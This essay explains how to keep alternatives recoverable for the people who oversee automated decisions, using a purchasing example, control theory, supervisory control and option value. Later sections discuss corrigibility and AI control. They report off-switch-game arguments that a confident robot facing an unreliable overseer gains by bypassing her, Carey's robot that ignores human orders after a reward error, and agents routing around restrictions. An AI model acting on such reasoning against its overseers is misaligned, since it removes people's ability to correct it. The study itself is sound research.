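# Preserving recoverable alternatives so that humans can intervene in automated decisions

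## What it takes for an alternative to stay recoverable

Software now makes or carries out many decisions that people used to make, such as which supplier gets an order, which payment goes through, or which code change reaches customers. Organisations often keep a person in a position to intervene. That person may be able to stop the system but no longer be able to choose any of the other outcomes that were available before. For example, cancelling an order does not bring back another supplier's expired offer. Several fields deal with keeping such options available, including control theory, decision theory, human factors (the study of how people work with machines), software engineering, research on AI agents, and law. They use different words for overlapping ideas, and one small example is enough to define the terms.

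### The purchasing case

A company's purchasing system has to buy spare parts. Three suppliers have made offers that company rules allow: A at 10,000 euros, B at 10,400 and C at 12,900, against a budget limit of 13,000. The system ranks A first on price and places the order at 16:00. B's offer expires at 17:00, but the reviewer who checks such orders is in a meeting until 17:30. When she returns, she prefers B because A's last two deliveries came late, which the price comparison left out. She cancels the order and A confirms without charge, but B's offer has expired, so the only other supplier left is C, at 2,500 euros more than B.

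The reviewer did not get the supplier she wanted, even though nothing malfunctioned. The system has what people usually mean by *runtime controllability* in an AI agent, which is that it stops, changes course or accepts limits when signalled to do so while running. (Control theory defines controllability more strictly: there must be inputs that can steer the system from any state to any other in finite time.)

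She is the *overseer*, the one entitled to intervene in the system's decision. In other settings, the overseer might be a committee or a public authority. An *admissible alternative* is an option that meets the limits set for the decision (law, safety, budget, policy), whether or not the system prefers it. B lost the ranking by 400 euros but was admissible because it broke no limit. A supplier asking 13,500 euros would not have been admissible, nor would one under sanctions, whatever its price.

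The *commitment point* is the moment after which at least one admissible alternative can no longer be obtained at acceptable cost. The order went out at 16:00, but A cancels for free, so the company could still have chosen any of the three until 17:00. The commitment point is therefore 17:00, even though the system did nothing at that moment. If A had charged 3,000 euros for cancelling, switching to B would have cost 13,400 euros in total, which is over the budget, and the commitment point would have been 16:00.

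A *recoverable alternative* is an admissible alternative that the overseer can still bring about with the means, knowledge, authority and time available. Recoverability therefore depends on the person, the means and the deadline, and a claim that an alternative is recoverable is incomplete without all three. At 16:30, the reviewer could not bring about B because she was in a meeting with her phone off. She could have done so with her phone on and an approval app installed, as could a colleague at the next desk with the same signing rights. After the order went out at 16:00, the company had an hour to change its decision before the commitment point, but the reviewer could not bring about B at any time in that hour.

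The *recoverability horizon* is the latest moment at which some available intervention still has a stated chance of success, and researchers can measure it. The *intervention window* runs from the first usable sign of trouble to that horizon. C would count as a *fallback* if someone had kept it ready and checked it in advance in case the order with A fell through, but in the story it is just the option that remains. If A had already shipped the parts and agreed to take them back for a refund, the refund would be *compensation*, a new action that offsets the effects of an earlier action that can't be undone.

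Two further terms describe how an AI agent behaves towards the people who might stop it. *Interruptibility* means that people can interrupt an agent without it learning to avoid or seek interruption. *Corrigibility* means that the agent accepts correction and shutdown and does not undermine or manipulate those who correct it. A purchasing agent with both properties could still have lost B in the way described, because B's deadline passed without the agent resisting anyone.

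### Four ways to lose supplier B

The reviewer can recover B only if the offer still exists, she knows about it, she has the authority to choose it, and she can reach it in time.

In the original story, the offer has expired. At 17:30 the reviewer has the full file, the authority and enough time to act, but only B can reopen the offer. The system could also have eliminated the option earlier by its own action. Many purchasing procedures include notifying the losing bidders when the order goes out. If B received a notice at 16:01 and immediately sold its stock to someone else, the option was lost 59 minutes before the offer officially expired.

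Now suppose the reviewer is back at 16:15 and B's offer is open. Her screen shows that the order has gone to A, with a cancel button beside it, but no other offers or expiry times. She may cancel, plan to look for another supplier in the morning, and learn of B's offer too late. Showing a person only some of the options is common. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers tools in which a person and a software agent explore data together, and in 20 of its 36 papers the agent offers a few options instead of the full set. This can help a busy user, but it also means that the agent determines which alternatives the person knows about, and an overseer who wants a different one has to find it without help.

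An alternative is not recoverable if the reviewer lacks the authority to choose it, even when every other condition is met. Suppose the reviewer is at her desk at 16:15 with all three offers in view, but her role allows her to cancel orders of any size and to place orders only up to 5,000 euros. She can cancel A but cannot order B, and the purchasing manager, who can, has gone home. Most organisations grant permission to cancel and permission to choose separately, so a company that checks only whether its reviewer can cancel will overestimate what she can do.

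Time is the condition people most often misjudge, because an option can still be open when too little time remains to take it. The reviewer returns at 16:50, sees B, and has the authority to order. B's offer closes at 17:00, but accepting it requires a credit check that takes twenty minutes. B has therefore been out of reach since 16:40, although every screen still lists it as available.

Each repair depends on someone different. B has to keep the offer open longer, the interface designer has to improve the screen, management has to raise the reviewer's signing limit, and the finance department has to speed up the credit check. Raising the reviewer's signing limit would not help her at 17:30.

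### An alternative needs a route to it

Investigators face the same issue after the fact, when they ask whether someone could have acted differently. A standard formal tool for such questions is the structural causal model, a set of variables in which an equation determines each variable from other variables or outside circumstances. To find out what would have happened had one variable been different, the analyst replaces its equation with a chosen value and recomputes the rest. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026), in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, object that this replacement requires no resources in the model but may be impossible for anyone in the real situation.

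Their simplest example has four yes-or-no variables: whether an alarm sounds, whether the response window is long enough, whether the human aborts, and whether harm follows. The human aborts exactly when the alarm sounds and the window is long enough, and harm follows exactly when the human does not abort. Suppose the alarm sounded but the window was too short, so the human did not abort and harm followed. Overwriting "abort" with "yes" removes the harm, which an investigator may mistake for proof that the human could have prevented it. The overwriting skips the equation under which an abort needs a long enough window, so it matches no action open to the human. They suggest investigating whatever fixed the length of the window instead: the speed of the automation, delays in the interface, the design of the early warning.

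Chakraborty and colleagues keep the causal model unchanged and restrict which changes count as alternatives for a given agent. Each agent controls certain variables, observes certain things and holds a stock of resources such as time, money or a share of a quorum. Every elementary action uses resources and has a *gate*, a condition that must hold before the agent can take the action. The gate may depend on what the agent can see, what resources are left and what has already happened. Rules and contracts add further gate conditions. A sequence of actions is executable if, at each step, the gate condition holds and the agent has enough resources for the action. An outcome φ is feasible for agent *i*, written ⟨*i*⟩φ, exactly when some executable sequence of *i*'s own actions makes φ true. The test is what the agent was "enabled, authorized, informed, and resourced to do", which is very close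 to the four conditions above.

For the reviewer, the route to B has two steps, cancelling A and accepting B. The gate on the second step might read:

> accept B is open ⇔ (offer has not expired) ∧ (B is visible to the reviewer) ∧ (signing limit ≥ 10,400) ∧ (minutes left ≥ minutes needed)

At 17:30 the first term is false, so no sequence of her actions ends with B. The cancel button opens the first step but does not affect the second.

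Recovering an alternative often takes more than one person. Chakraborty and colleagues analyze a pause switch that halts a system under attack only if at least *k* of *n* designated people approve while a proposal window is open. When *k* is two or more, no single signer can prevent the loss, but any group of *k* signers with the resources to act can. After the window closes, no one can. Similarly, if a company requires two signatures for orders above 10,000 euros, the reviewer and the manager can recover B only by acting together, so "the overseer" in that company has to mean both of them.

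They also prove that giving an agent more resources never removes an option that was already feasible, assuming no gate closes because the agent has more. Real procedures can break this assumption. For example, a fast-track route reserved for departments with small budgets closes to a department whose budget grows too large.

Chakraborty and colleagues show that deciding whether any executable sequence of limited length leads to a given outcome is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed sequence quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. This doesn't matter with three suppliers, but in an operation with hundreds of interlocking permissions and deadlines, it is a reason to record a working sequence for each important alternative in advance rather than rely on someone to find one under pressure.

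The framework has limits that matter particularly for recovery. It contains no chance events or feedback loops, and each controlled variable can change only once along any sequence. It can therefore represent a reviewer who overrides an order, but not one who later restores it.

### Levels of automation

Engineers were ranking systems by what they leave to the human long before AI agents became a concern. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the prevailing view that a system was either automated or not. In the condensed wording that later authors use, the middle levels distinguish systems by how many alternatives they show a person and how long the person has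 to veto an action.

| Level | What the computer does | The reviewer's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Sees A, B and C |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Sees A and B |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Sees A |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The order with A waits for her |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Can block A until the time runs out |
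| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Learns of the order after 16:00 |

At level 1, the human works without any help from the computer. At level 8, the computer informs the human only on request, and by level 10 it ignores the human altogether. The 1978 wording differed at the low end, where, as *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) paraphrases it, the human does everything up to the point where the computer carries out the decision.

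Levels 2 to 4 concern what the overseer knows, and level 6 concerns time. The scale doesn't cover whether the options shown are still available. At level 5, the purchasing system does nothing without approval, but the reviewer can still lose B. If she returns at 17:30 and rejects the order with A, she finds that B expired at 17:00. A level 6 system with a generous veto period, until 17:45, would leave her no better off. She could use the veto to stop the order with A, but she can be sure of still having B only if the veto period ends before B's offer expires.

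Critics have complained that the scale gives designers no guidance, though *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that the original was never meant to. Ben Shneiderman makes a more fundamental objection in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which is that a single line from human control to computer autonomy implies that more of one means less of the other. He would use two separate axes and aim for high levels of both. In the purchasing case, for example, a system that places orders by itself and also asks B to extend its offer until the reviewer is back is more automated than the one in the story, and it leaves her with more to choose from. The 2025 review of visual analytics still used the old scale to sort its systems, and found only five of the ten levels represented.

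### Closure before commitment

Two self-published preprints from 2026 try to define when a choice has actually closed. Both are conceptual and untested. Andrzej Skulski describes a point after which no independent alternative can meaningfully change a system's course. He argues that a system can reach this point before commitment and before any visible error, while everything still looks coherent. Human oversight then exists formally but has no effect. The reviewer's afternoon is a milder case, because she lost B before the company did but kept C, so her oversight was weakened but could still have some effect.

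*Binding, Irreversibility, and the Loss of Neutral Return* (Skulski, Macdonald and Nowak, 2026) draws the line elsewhere, at the moment when a system loses the ability to carry on as it would have without a particular output. The paper calls this ability "neutral return" and distinguishes it from formal reversibility. Suppose the reviewer comes back at 16:20, with B open and all four conditions met. B is recoverable by the definition above, but she is not back where she was. Choosing B before 16:00 would have meant picking one of three offers, and now it means overturning an order, perhaps with a written justification and an awkward call to A. The paper develops the idea through a single constructed case in which the facts stay the same and only the framing of the model's output changes. An experiment could test whether real reviewers behave differently in the two situations by giving them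 the same three offers, telling half of them that the order with A has already gone out, and counting how many in each group choose B.

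## Why a controllable system can be beyond recovery

An overseer may be unable to recover some alternatives even if the system is controllable in the control theorist's sense. Controllability means that the system can be steered between any two states in finite time. It places no limit on how strong the inputs are, which states the system passes through, how long the transition takes, or who supplies the inputs. A car approaching an obstacle illustrates the difference.

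### Kalman's test and a braking car

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, describes a linear system by the equation

> dx/dt = Fx + Gu

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers that holds everything about the past that affects the future, and u is the list of inputs. The matrix F gives the way the state changes by itself, and G gives the effect of the inputs. Kalman calls the system completely controllable if no change of coordinates reveals a group of state variables that neither the inputs nor the other variables affect. Such a group would follow its own course whatever anyone did. When F and G are constant, the system is controllable exactly when

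> rank [G, FG, F²G, …, Fⁿ⁻¹G] = n

The columns of G are the directions in which the inputs push the state directly. The columns of FG are the directions those pushes take after the system's own dynamics act on them, and so on. The rank counts the independent directions, so a rank of n means the inputs can move the state in every direction.

For a car on a straight road, the state consists of position and speed, so n is 2. The input is acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. The pedals change the speed directly, which gives G = (0, 1), and the speed changes the position, which gives FG = (1, 0). These two directions are independent, so the rank is 2 and the car is controllable.

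Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s², and an obstacle appears 60 m ahead. At speed v and maximum braking b, a car needs v²/2b to stop, which here is 400/10 = 40 m. An automatic system that brakes at once stops the car 20 m short of the obstacle. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 m before braking, so needs 70 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The situation is recoverable by automatic braking but not by the driver, although the rank is 2 in both cases.

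### What the rank test leaves out

Kalman requires the inputs to be piecewise continuous, which allows occasional jumps, but doesn't limit how large the inputs can be. Without such a limit, a controllable system with constant F and G can complete any transfer in an arbitrarily short time, so a deadline doesn't rule out any transfer. In theory, the car could stop in a hundredth of a second by braking at 2,000 m/s², which is 400 times what its brakes can do.

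*Mathematical Control Theory* (Sontag, 1998) gives a simple example of a system with limited inputs, dx/dt = −x + u, where u is strictly between −1 and 1. The system passes the rank test for controllability, but it can't get from 0 to 2, because x falls whenever it is between 1 and 2, whatever the input.

Changing a sign gives the system dx/dt = x + u, with the same limits on u. At x = 0.5, an input of −0.9 moves the state back towards 0. At x = 2, the state grows under every permitted input and never returns. This system also passes the rank test, but it cannot recover once x reaches 1, even with no obstacle or deadline.

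Sontag's general result is that bounded inputs can steer a linear system between any two states exactly when the system passes the rank test and every eigenvalue of F has zero real part. Roughly, the second condition means that the system neither decays nor grows exponentially when left alone. The car meets both conditions, so the limit on its brakes doesn't by itself put any state out of reach. In the equations, even the late driver can bring the car to rest at 50 m, by stopping at 70 m and reversing 20 m, but the actual road has an obstacle at 60 m. The obstacle and the braking limit together cause the crash, since brakes capable of 6.7 m/s² would have stopped the car in the remaining 30 m.

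When inputs have limits, deadlines also matter. This car needs 4 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so neither the driver nor the computer can meet a 3-second deadline.

The controllability test also doesn't account for who operates the brake. It depends only on F and G, which are the same for a computer and a driver, and neither includes the driver's 1.5-second delay. Recoverability depends on the available interventions as well as the state of the machine, as *RESCUE* (2026) also found for robots.

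### Recovery without control

A system can also return to safety when nobody can control it. A hot drink cools roughly according to dx/dt = −x, where x is the difference between the drink's temperature and the room's, in suitable units. From x = 8, the difference falls below 1 after about 2.1 units of time. The drink has no input, so G is zero and the rank is 0, but it returns to room temperature from any starting point.

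Lecture notes from Purdue University contain a discrete-time version. With no input, their two-variable system goes to zero from every starting state in two steps, but some states can't be reached from zero with any input. The notes use "controllable" to mean that a system can be brought to zero, so they call this system controllable but not reachable. It is not controllable by the definition at the start of this section, which requires steering between any two states.

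This kind of recovery leads only to the resting state. If the overseer wants that state, a stable system returns to it even when the overseer is absent. An overseer who wants the drink to stay at 60 degrees needs a source of heat.

### The states from which recovery is possible

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory, which deals with systems that must stay within limits. Let K be the set of permitted states. In Aubin's *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (1999), the *viability kernel* of K is the set of states from which at least one possible course of the system stays in K forever. The *capture basin* of a target is the set of states from which at least one course reaches the target in finite time.

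Recovery also requires the system to stay within the limits throughout its course. *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives* (2021) includes this requirement in its definition of a capture basin, and the rest of this section does the same.

For the car, let K contain the states in which it has not passed the obstacle and is not reversing, and let d be its distance from the obstacle. The viability kernel is then the set of states with

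> d ≥ v²/10

Nagumo's 1942 theorem, on which Aubin builds, provides a way to check this. For a system without inputs, it implies that a closed set is viable if, at every point, the system's velocity points into the set or along its edge. With inputs, at least one available velocity has to do so. On the edge of the car's kernel, v² equals 10d. Under full braking, v² and 10d both fall at a rate of 10v per second, so the state stays on the edge until the car stops at the obstacle. With any lighter braking, the state leaves the kernel and a collision becomes unavoidable.

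A car that can stay safe may still be unable to reach a particular place. Suppose the driver of a following van wants the car to stop in a lay-by 35 m ahead. Automatic braking can keep the car from hitting the obstacle, but the car needs 40 m to stop, so it cannot stop in the lay-by. It is therefore inside the viability kernel but outside the capture basin of the lay-by.

The purchasing company was in a similar position at 17:30, when it could still buy from C but had left the capture basin of B. A recoverable alternative therefore corresponds more closely to the capture basin than to the viability kernel, which the overseer can use to check whether any acceptable course remains.

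A recoverable alternative also has a deadline, which the general definition of a capture basin does not include. *Dynamic Decision Modeling for Viable Short and Long Term Production Policies* (2025) adds one by defining the capture basin at each time t as the set of states from which some permitted policy reaches the target at a fixed time T without breaking the limits in between. The paper calculates this set by minimising a cost that includes a penalty for leaving the permitted states. The lowest attainable cost satisfies a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, a standard equation of optimal control that relates the best result from one state to the best results from the states just after it.

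#### How delay shrinks these sets

If the person at the controls needs τ seconds to react, the car covers a further vτ metres at its original speed. The condition for recovery becomes

> d ≥ vτ + v²/10

| Speed | Distance needed with immediate braking | Distance needed with a 1.5-second reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 25 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 70 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 135 m |

With an obstacle 60 m away, an automatic system that brakes immediately can stop the car in time at speeds up to about 24.5 m/s, but the driver can do so only up to about 18.1 m/s. The automatic system can recover from every state that the driver can, and from others as well.

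The same calculation gives the recoverability horizon. At 20 m/s, the automatic system can wait until the car is 40 m from the obstacle, so it has an intervention window of one second if the obstacle comes into view at 60 m. The driver would have had to see the obstacle at 70 m, half a second earlier, and so has no intervention window, even though the car is still 3 seconds away at its current speed.

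Delay does more harm in an unstable system, where deviations grow on their own. In the example dx/dt = x + u, the overseer can bring the state back as long as x stays between −1 and 1. If nobody acts for time τ, x grows by a factor of e^τ, so x must start within e^−τ of zero to remain recoverable. A delay of one unit cuts the recoverable range to about 37 percent of its original width, and a delay of two cuts it to about 14 percent.

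#### Inevitable collision states

In robotics, a vehicle is in an *inevitable collision state* when nothing can prevent it from crashing. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines this as a state from which every path the vehicle can follow eventually passes through a forbidden state. A single feasible path that avoids collision for ever is enough to rule this out. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so it needs a safe path that it can keep flying.

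Inevitable collision states are the permitted states outside the viability kernel. The car at 60 m is not in such a state, because immediate braking would prevent a collision. But the late driver still collides, so a calculation based only on the vehicle can overestimate what an overseer can recover.

### Dead ends in discrete systems

Orders, approvals and offers change in steps, so models of continuous motion don't suit them well. Kalman pointed out that the discrete counterpart of a completely controllable system is what the automata theorist Edward Moore called a strongly connected machine. In such a machine, some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other. Few business processes have this property. For example, a process usually can't return to an earlier state once an offer has expired. A more practical requirement is that the process can still reach an acceptable end.

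In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory, which models a system as a set of states and the events that lead from one state to another. A supervisor watches the events and can block those the theory calls controllable. It can only respond to uncontrollable events, such as a machine breakdown. The designer marks the states that count as a completed task and specifies which sequences of events are acceptable.

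The theory also uses "controllable" to describe specifications, in a different sense from Kalman's. A specification is controllable if, after any acceptable sequence of events, every uncontrollable event that can occur next keeps the sequence acceptable. A supervisor can then enforce the specification by blocking only events that it has the power to block.

A supervised system is *nonblocking* if it can still reach a marked state from every state it can get into. This condition is separate from controllability, as a three-state version of the purchasing case shows. The system starts in Open, and the only marked state is Ordered.

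| Present state | Event | Next state | Can the supervisor block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The system places an order | Ordered | Yes |
| Open | The system declines all offers | Closed | Yes |
| Ordered | The supplier withdraws | Open | No |

Suppose the specification is that the company never has two orders running at once. Every sequence in this small system meets it. The specification is controllable because the only uncontrollable event, the supplier's withdrawal, never breaks it. Yet the system may decline all offers and move to Closed without violating the specification. No event leads out of Closed, so the system can then no longer buy the parts.

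A supervisor could prevent this by blocking both events in Open, but the system would then never place an order. Ramadge and Wonham look for a *maximally permissive* supervisor, which enforces the specification, keeps the system nonblocking and forbids only what it must. Here it blocks only "decline all offers". The system can still place an order, and place another if the supplier withdraws.

For a larger system with a finite number of states, a computer can find this supervisor by elimination:

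1. Remove the states that break the specification and those from which no marked state is reachable.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state.
3. Repeat until nothing changes, then block the controllable events that lead from the remaining states to removed ones.

If the starting state survives, the result is the most permissive solution. There is always exactly one such solution, because combining two controllable specifications gives a more permissive one that is still controllable.

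Expiry dates make the problem harder. If the offers in the example can all expire while the system is in Open, the starting state, then an uncontrollable event leads directly from Open to Closed. The elimination then removes Open, so no supervisor can guarantee that the company will still be able to buy. In the original story, the company couldn't prevent B's offer from expiring, but a supervisor could have blocked the automatic notice that might lead B to sell its stock early.

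Nonblocking also protects less than an overseer may want. If an order with A, B or C counts as a completed task, the system remains nonblocking after B becomes unavailable, because it can still order from C. A designer who wants to protect B has to check separately that an order with B is still reachable, at least until the decision is final. The basic theory also models the order of events but not their timing, so it can't be used to work out whether the reviewer has ten minutes left or two.

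### Interventions that work but no longer help

A supervisor can keep the power to block an event even when blocking it no longer changes the outcome. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, describe this problem in groups of AI agents that learn and share work. In their example, some agents plan delivery routes, others check them, and others send out vehicles. At first every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it. Over time, the checking agents save verified routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore broken communication links. When the supervisor next withholds routes to a region, vehicles still enter it using stored routes, so the restriction is what Han and Boyle call "operable but ineffective".

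One proposal is to judge each intervention by its risk and its service. Risk is the worst-case probability that the prohibited effect still occurs over a set period, allowing for the ways the agents may adapt. Service is the amount of useful work that continues. An intervention is feasible if the supervisor has the authority and resources to use it, its risk is below a ceiling, and its service is above a floor. The system preserves intervention as it grows if at least one feasible intervention exists at every step.

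Suppose the risk can be at most 1 percent and deliveries must stay at or above 80 percent of normal. Withholding routes might meet both limits at first, with a risk of 0.5 percent and deliveries at 90 percent, but later fail because the risk has risen to 40 percent. Shutting everything down would reduce both risk and deliveries to zero, so it would never qualify.

For the delivery example, Han and Boyle propose a gate that lets a vehicle leave only with a current authorisation for its region. The supervisor has to test the gate and have the right to use it while withholding routes still works. Agents can then keep their stored plans, because no vehicle can leave without authorisation. The gate works only while every vehicle has to pass through it, so Han and Boyle would recheck it whenever someone adds a communication link or delegates the power to dispatch.

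Even when a feasible intervention exists, the supervisor must be able to identify it from the available records and carry it out in time. If the records omit a delegation of dispatch authority, the gate may work, but nobody can justify relying on it. The proposal is a research agenda without experimental results, and it depends on a worst-case risk that would be difficult to estimate for agents that can find new routes around a restriction.

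### Runtime controllability

In discussions of how to supervise AI, "control" has another meaning. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish it from oversight. Control operates before or while a system runs and aims to prevent failures, through technical limits or people who can act in real time. Oversight happens afterwards or through policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid them in future. Oversight that is meant to prevent a failure needs control as well. For example, a person alerted to an anomaly by an alarm also needs some means of acting on it.

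In these terms, the purchasing reviewer had lost control over the choice of B by 17:30 and had only oversight. She could find out why the price comparison had left out A's late deliveries and have someone correct it for the next order. To recover an alternative, an overseer needs control while the alternative still exists.

Manheim and Homewood add that the person's situation can change while the machine stays the same. A self-driving car may depend on a passenger to take over when rain blinds its sensors, and that safeguard disappears if the car is used to carry children. They also note that controllability in control theory depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. Engineers can write down F and G for a car, but nobody can for a general AI agent in an open environment, which helps explain why people who work on such agents define controllability more loosely.

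Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, give one such definition. An AI system is controllable in their sense if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs, and if it remains useful when no such signal is active. They list five properties that the system should have:

- **Authority:** higher-priority signals prevail over the user's task and the agent's plan.
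- **Interruptibility:** the agent halts in time and doesn't continue by another route, such as a different tool or a delegate. (Research on learning agents uses the word more narrowly.)
- **Runtime enforceability:** the system can block prohibited actions during operation and doesn't depend on training alone.
- **Persistence:** a restriction stays in force over long tasks and attempts to get around it.
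- **Auditability:** the system logs the relevant events so that people can inspect them.

A purchasing agent could have all five properties and still leave the reviewer with no option she wants. Suppose she returns at 18:00, after B's offer has expired and C has sold its stock. She tells the agent to cancel the order with A, and it does so immediately. It doesn't try to reorder through another account, it is still holding off the next morning, and the log is complete. If she then tells it to buy from B, it complies, but B replies that the parts are gone. Li and colleagues' definition would count all these responses as successes, because its conditions concern how the agent responds to a signal and don't cover which suppliers are still available when the signal arrives.

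## What an open alternative is worth, and what it costs

Supplier B might have kept its offer open until the reviewer came back, but it could have charged a fee. Without B, a reviewer who rejects A has to buy from C and pay 2,500 euros more. If she rejects the system's first choice one time in ten, holding B's offer saves the company 250 euros on average, so any fee below that is worth paying. The value of keeping an alternative open depends on how likely the overseer is to want it and how much she loses without it. Economists worked out how to calculate this value in the 1970s for decisions about wild land, and AI researchers later used the same reasoning to study when a machine has a reason to let people switch it off.

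### Waiting for better information

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year studied irreversible decisions, such as building in a wild valley. If a planner expects to learn more about the valley later, building now gives up the chance to use that information, a loss that a comparison of expected benefits leaves out. The planner should therefore be slower to build than if no information were coming. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*.

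Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the argument in two periods. In the first period the planner either builds, which is permanent, or leaves the land wild. A planner who has waited can still do either in the second period. Let P be the second-period benefit of wild land and D that of built land, both uncertain at the start. If the planner learns nothing in between, the best choice is whichever has the higher expected value, which gives max(E[P], E[D]). A planner who learns P and D before choosing gets the larger of the two every time, which on average gives E[max(P, D)]. The difference is the *quasi-option value*:

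> E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

It is never negative, and it is zero if nothing the planner could learn would change the choice.

Fisher and Hanemann illustrate quasi-option value with a wild relative of corn from a remote part of Mexico, which might allow breeders to produce a perennial crop. Using partly hypothetical figures, they estimate the land's expected future benefits at $3.111 billion with development and $0.763 billion without it. The quasi-option value is $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop the land immediately only if doing so brings at least that much more in the first period than preserving it.

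The formula assumes that the information arrives whether or not the planner builds. That is reasonable for laboratory research on a plant, but a company may be able to learn whether a supplier delivers on time only by ordering from it. The company could then learn more from a small trial order than from waiting. Waiting also helps only if there is something to learn, and an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to gather new information as a separate condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. For example, holding an order for review adds nothing if the reviewer will see only the price list that the system has already used.

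Economists agree about the irreversibility effect in all-or-nothing choices but disagree about it in choices of degree. For example, a firm might buy machines now and hire workers after it learns the price of its product. If workers can't easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price can lead the firm to buy more machines, which looks incautious. Larry Epstein treated such cases in 1980 as exceptions to the effect. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that the effect is a move towards whichever first step leaves the most freedom later, which need not be the smallest step. They find that, by this definition, the effect holds in Epstein's example too. They accept two real exceptions but consider them unlikely to matter in practice.

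### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot designed to serve a person has a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. U may be negative, and the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

1. It acts at once, bypassing the human, who gets U.
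2. It switches itself off, and the human gets 0.
3. It proposes the action and waits. The human then either lets it go ahead and gets U, or switches it off and gets 0.

The robot's objective is the human's benefit. A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so waiting yields E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot decides alone, the best it can achieve is max(E[U], 0). Its gain from waiting is therefore

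> E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the quasi-option value with U in place of D and 0 in place of P. The robot plays the planner's role, and the human's decision supplies the information that arrives later. The gain is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

The gain from waiting exists only because the human's choice depends on U, the action's value. If the off switch instead let the action through at random, with a fixed probability p regardless of U, waiting would yield p × E[U], which is never better than the best the robot can do alone.

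The game is simpler than the economists' problem because the robot loses nothing by waiting. The human is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

### A worked example

Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A perfect reviewer lets the good cases through and stops the bad ones, so waiting for her is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, which is 4 more than acting at once.

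If the reviewer errs with probability e in either direction, blocking good actions lowers the expected value of waiting by 8e, and letting bad ones through lowers it by 4e. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12e, which is more than the 4 from acting at once only if e is below one third. The two error rates can also differ. A reviewer who approves everything blocks no good actions but also stops no bad ones, so waiting for her is worth 4, and any loss from delay makes it worse than acting at once.

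The system could also start provisionally and let the reviewer undo the action afterwards. If undoing fails with probability q, a perfect reviewer yields 8 − 4q, since the failures matter only in the bad cases. This assumes that the action does no harm before she undoes it. With an imperfect reviewer as well, the gain over acting with no review is

> (1 − q)(4 − 12e)

If undoing a decision sometimes fails, the gain from review is smaller, but the reviewer still needs an error rate below one third.

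| Arrangement | Average value |
|---|---|
| Never act | 0 |
| Act at once, with no review | 4 |
| Wait for a perfect reviewer | 8 |
| Wait for a reviewer who errs 10 percent of the time | 6.8 |
| Start provisionally; perfect reviewer; undoing fails 25 percent of the time | 7 |
| Start provisionally; reviewer errs 10 percent; undoing fails 25 percent | 6.1 |

### When the agent's estimate is wrong

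These figures use the true probabilities, but an agent decides by its own estimates. Suppose it estimates a 0.99 chance of a good outcome when the true chance is 0.8. It then values acting at once at 9.7 and waiting at 9.9 − 10.1e, so it waits only if the reviewer errs less than about 2 percent of the time. It therefore bypasses a reviewer who errs 10 percent of the time, and gets 4 on average instead of the 6.8 it would get by waiting.

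Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the same trade-off for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ its slope, and Pr(C) the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's gain from waiting is

> σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decision responds to U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human intervened at random. When a confident robot has an unreliable overseer, the first term is small and the second is large, so the robot serves the human better by not waiting for her decision. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

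#### Errors in the objective

Making the agent less confident helps only if it is uncertain about the thing it has wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which the robot's uncertainty does not cover an error in its reward function. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign in the reward function, so the robot values the −50 outcome at 54. The risky action then always looks better to the robot, which takes it whatever the human orders. In half of those cases, or 5 percent of all games, this loses 50. Averaged over all games, the loss is 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the best outcome is worth.

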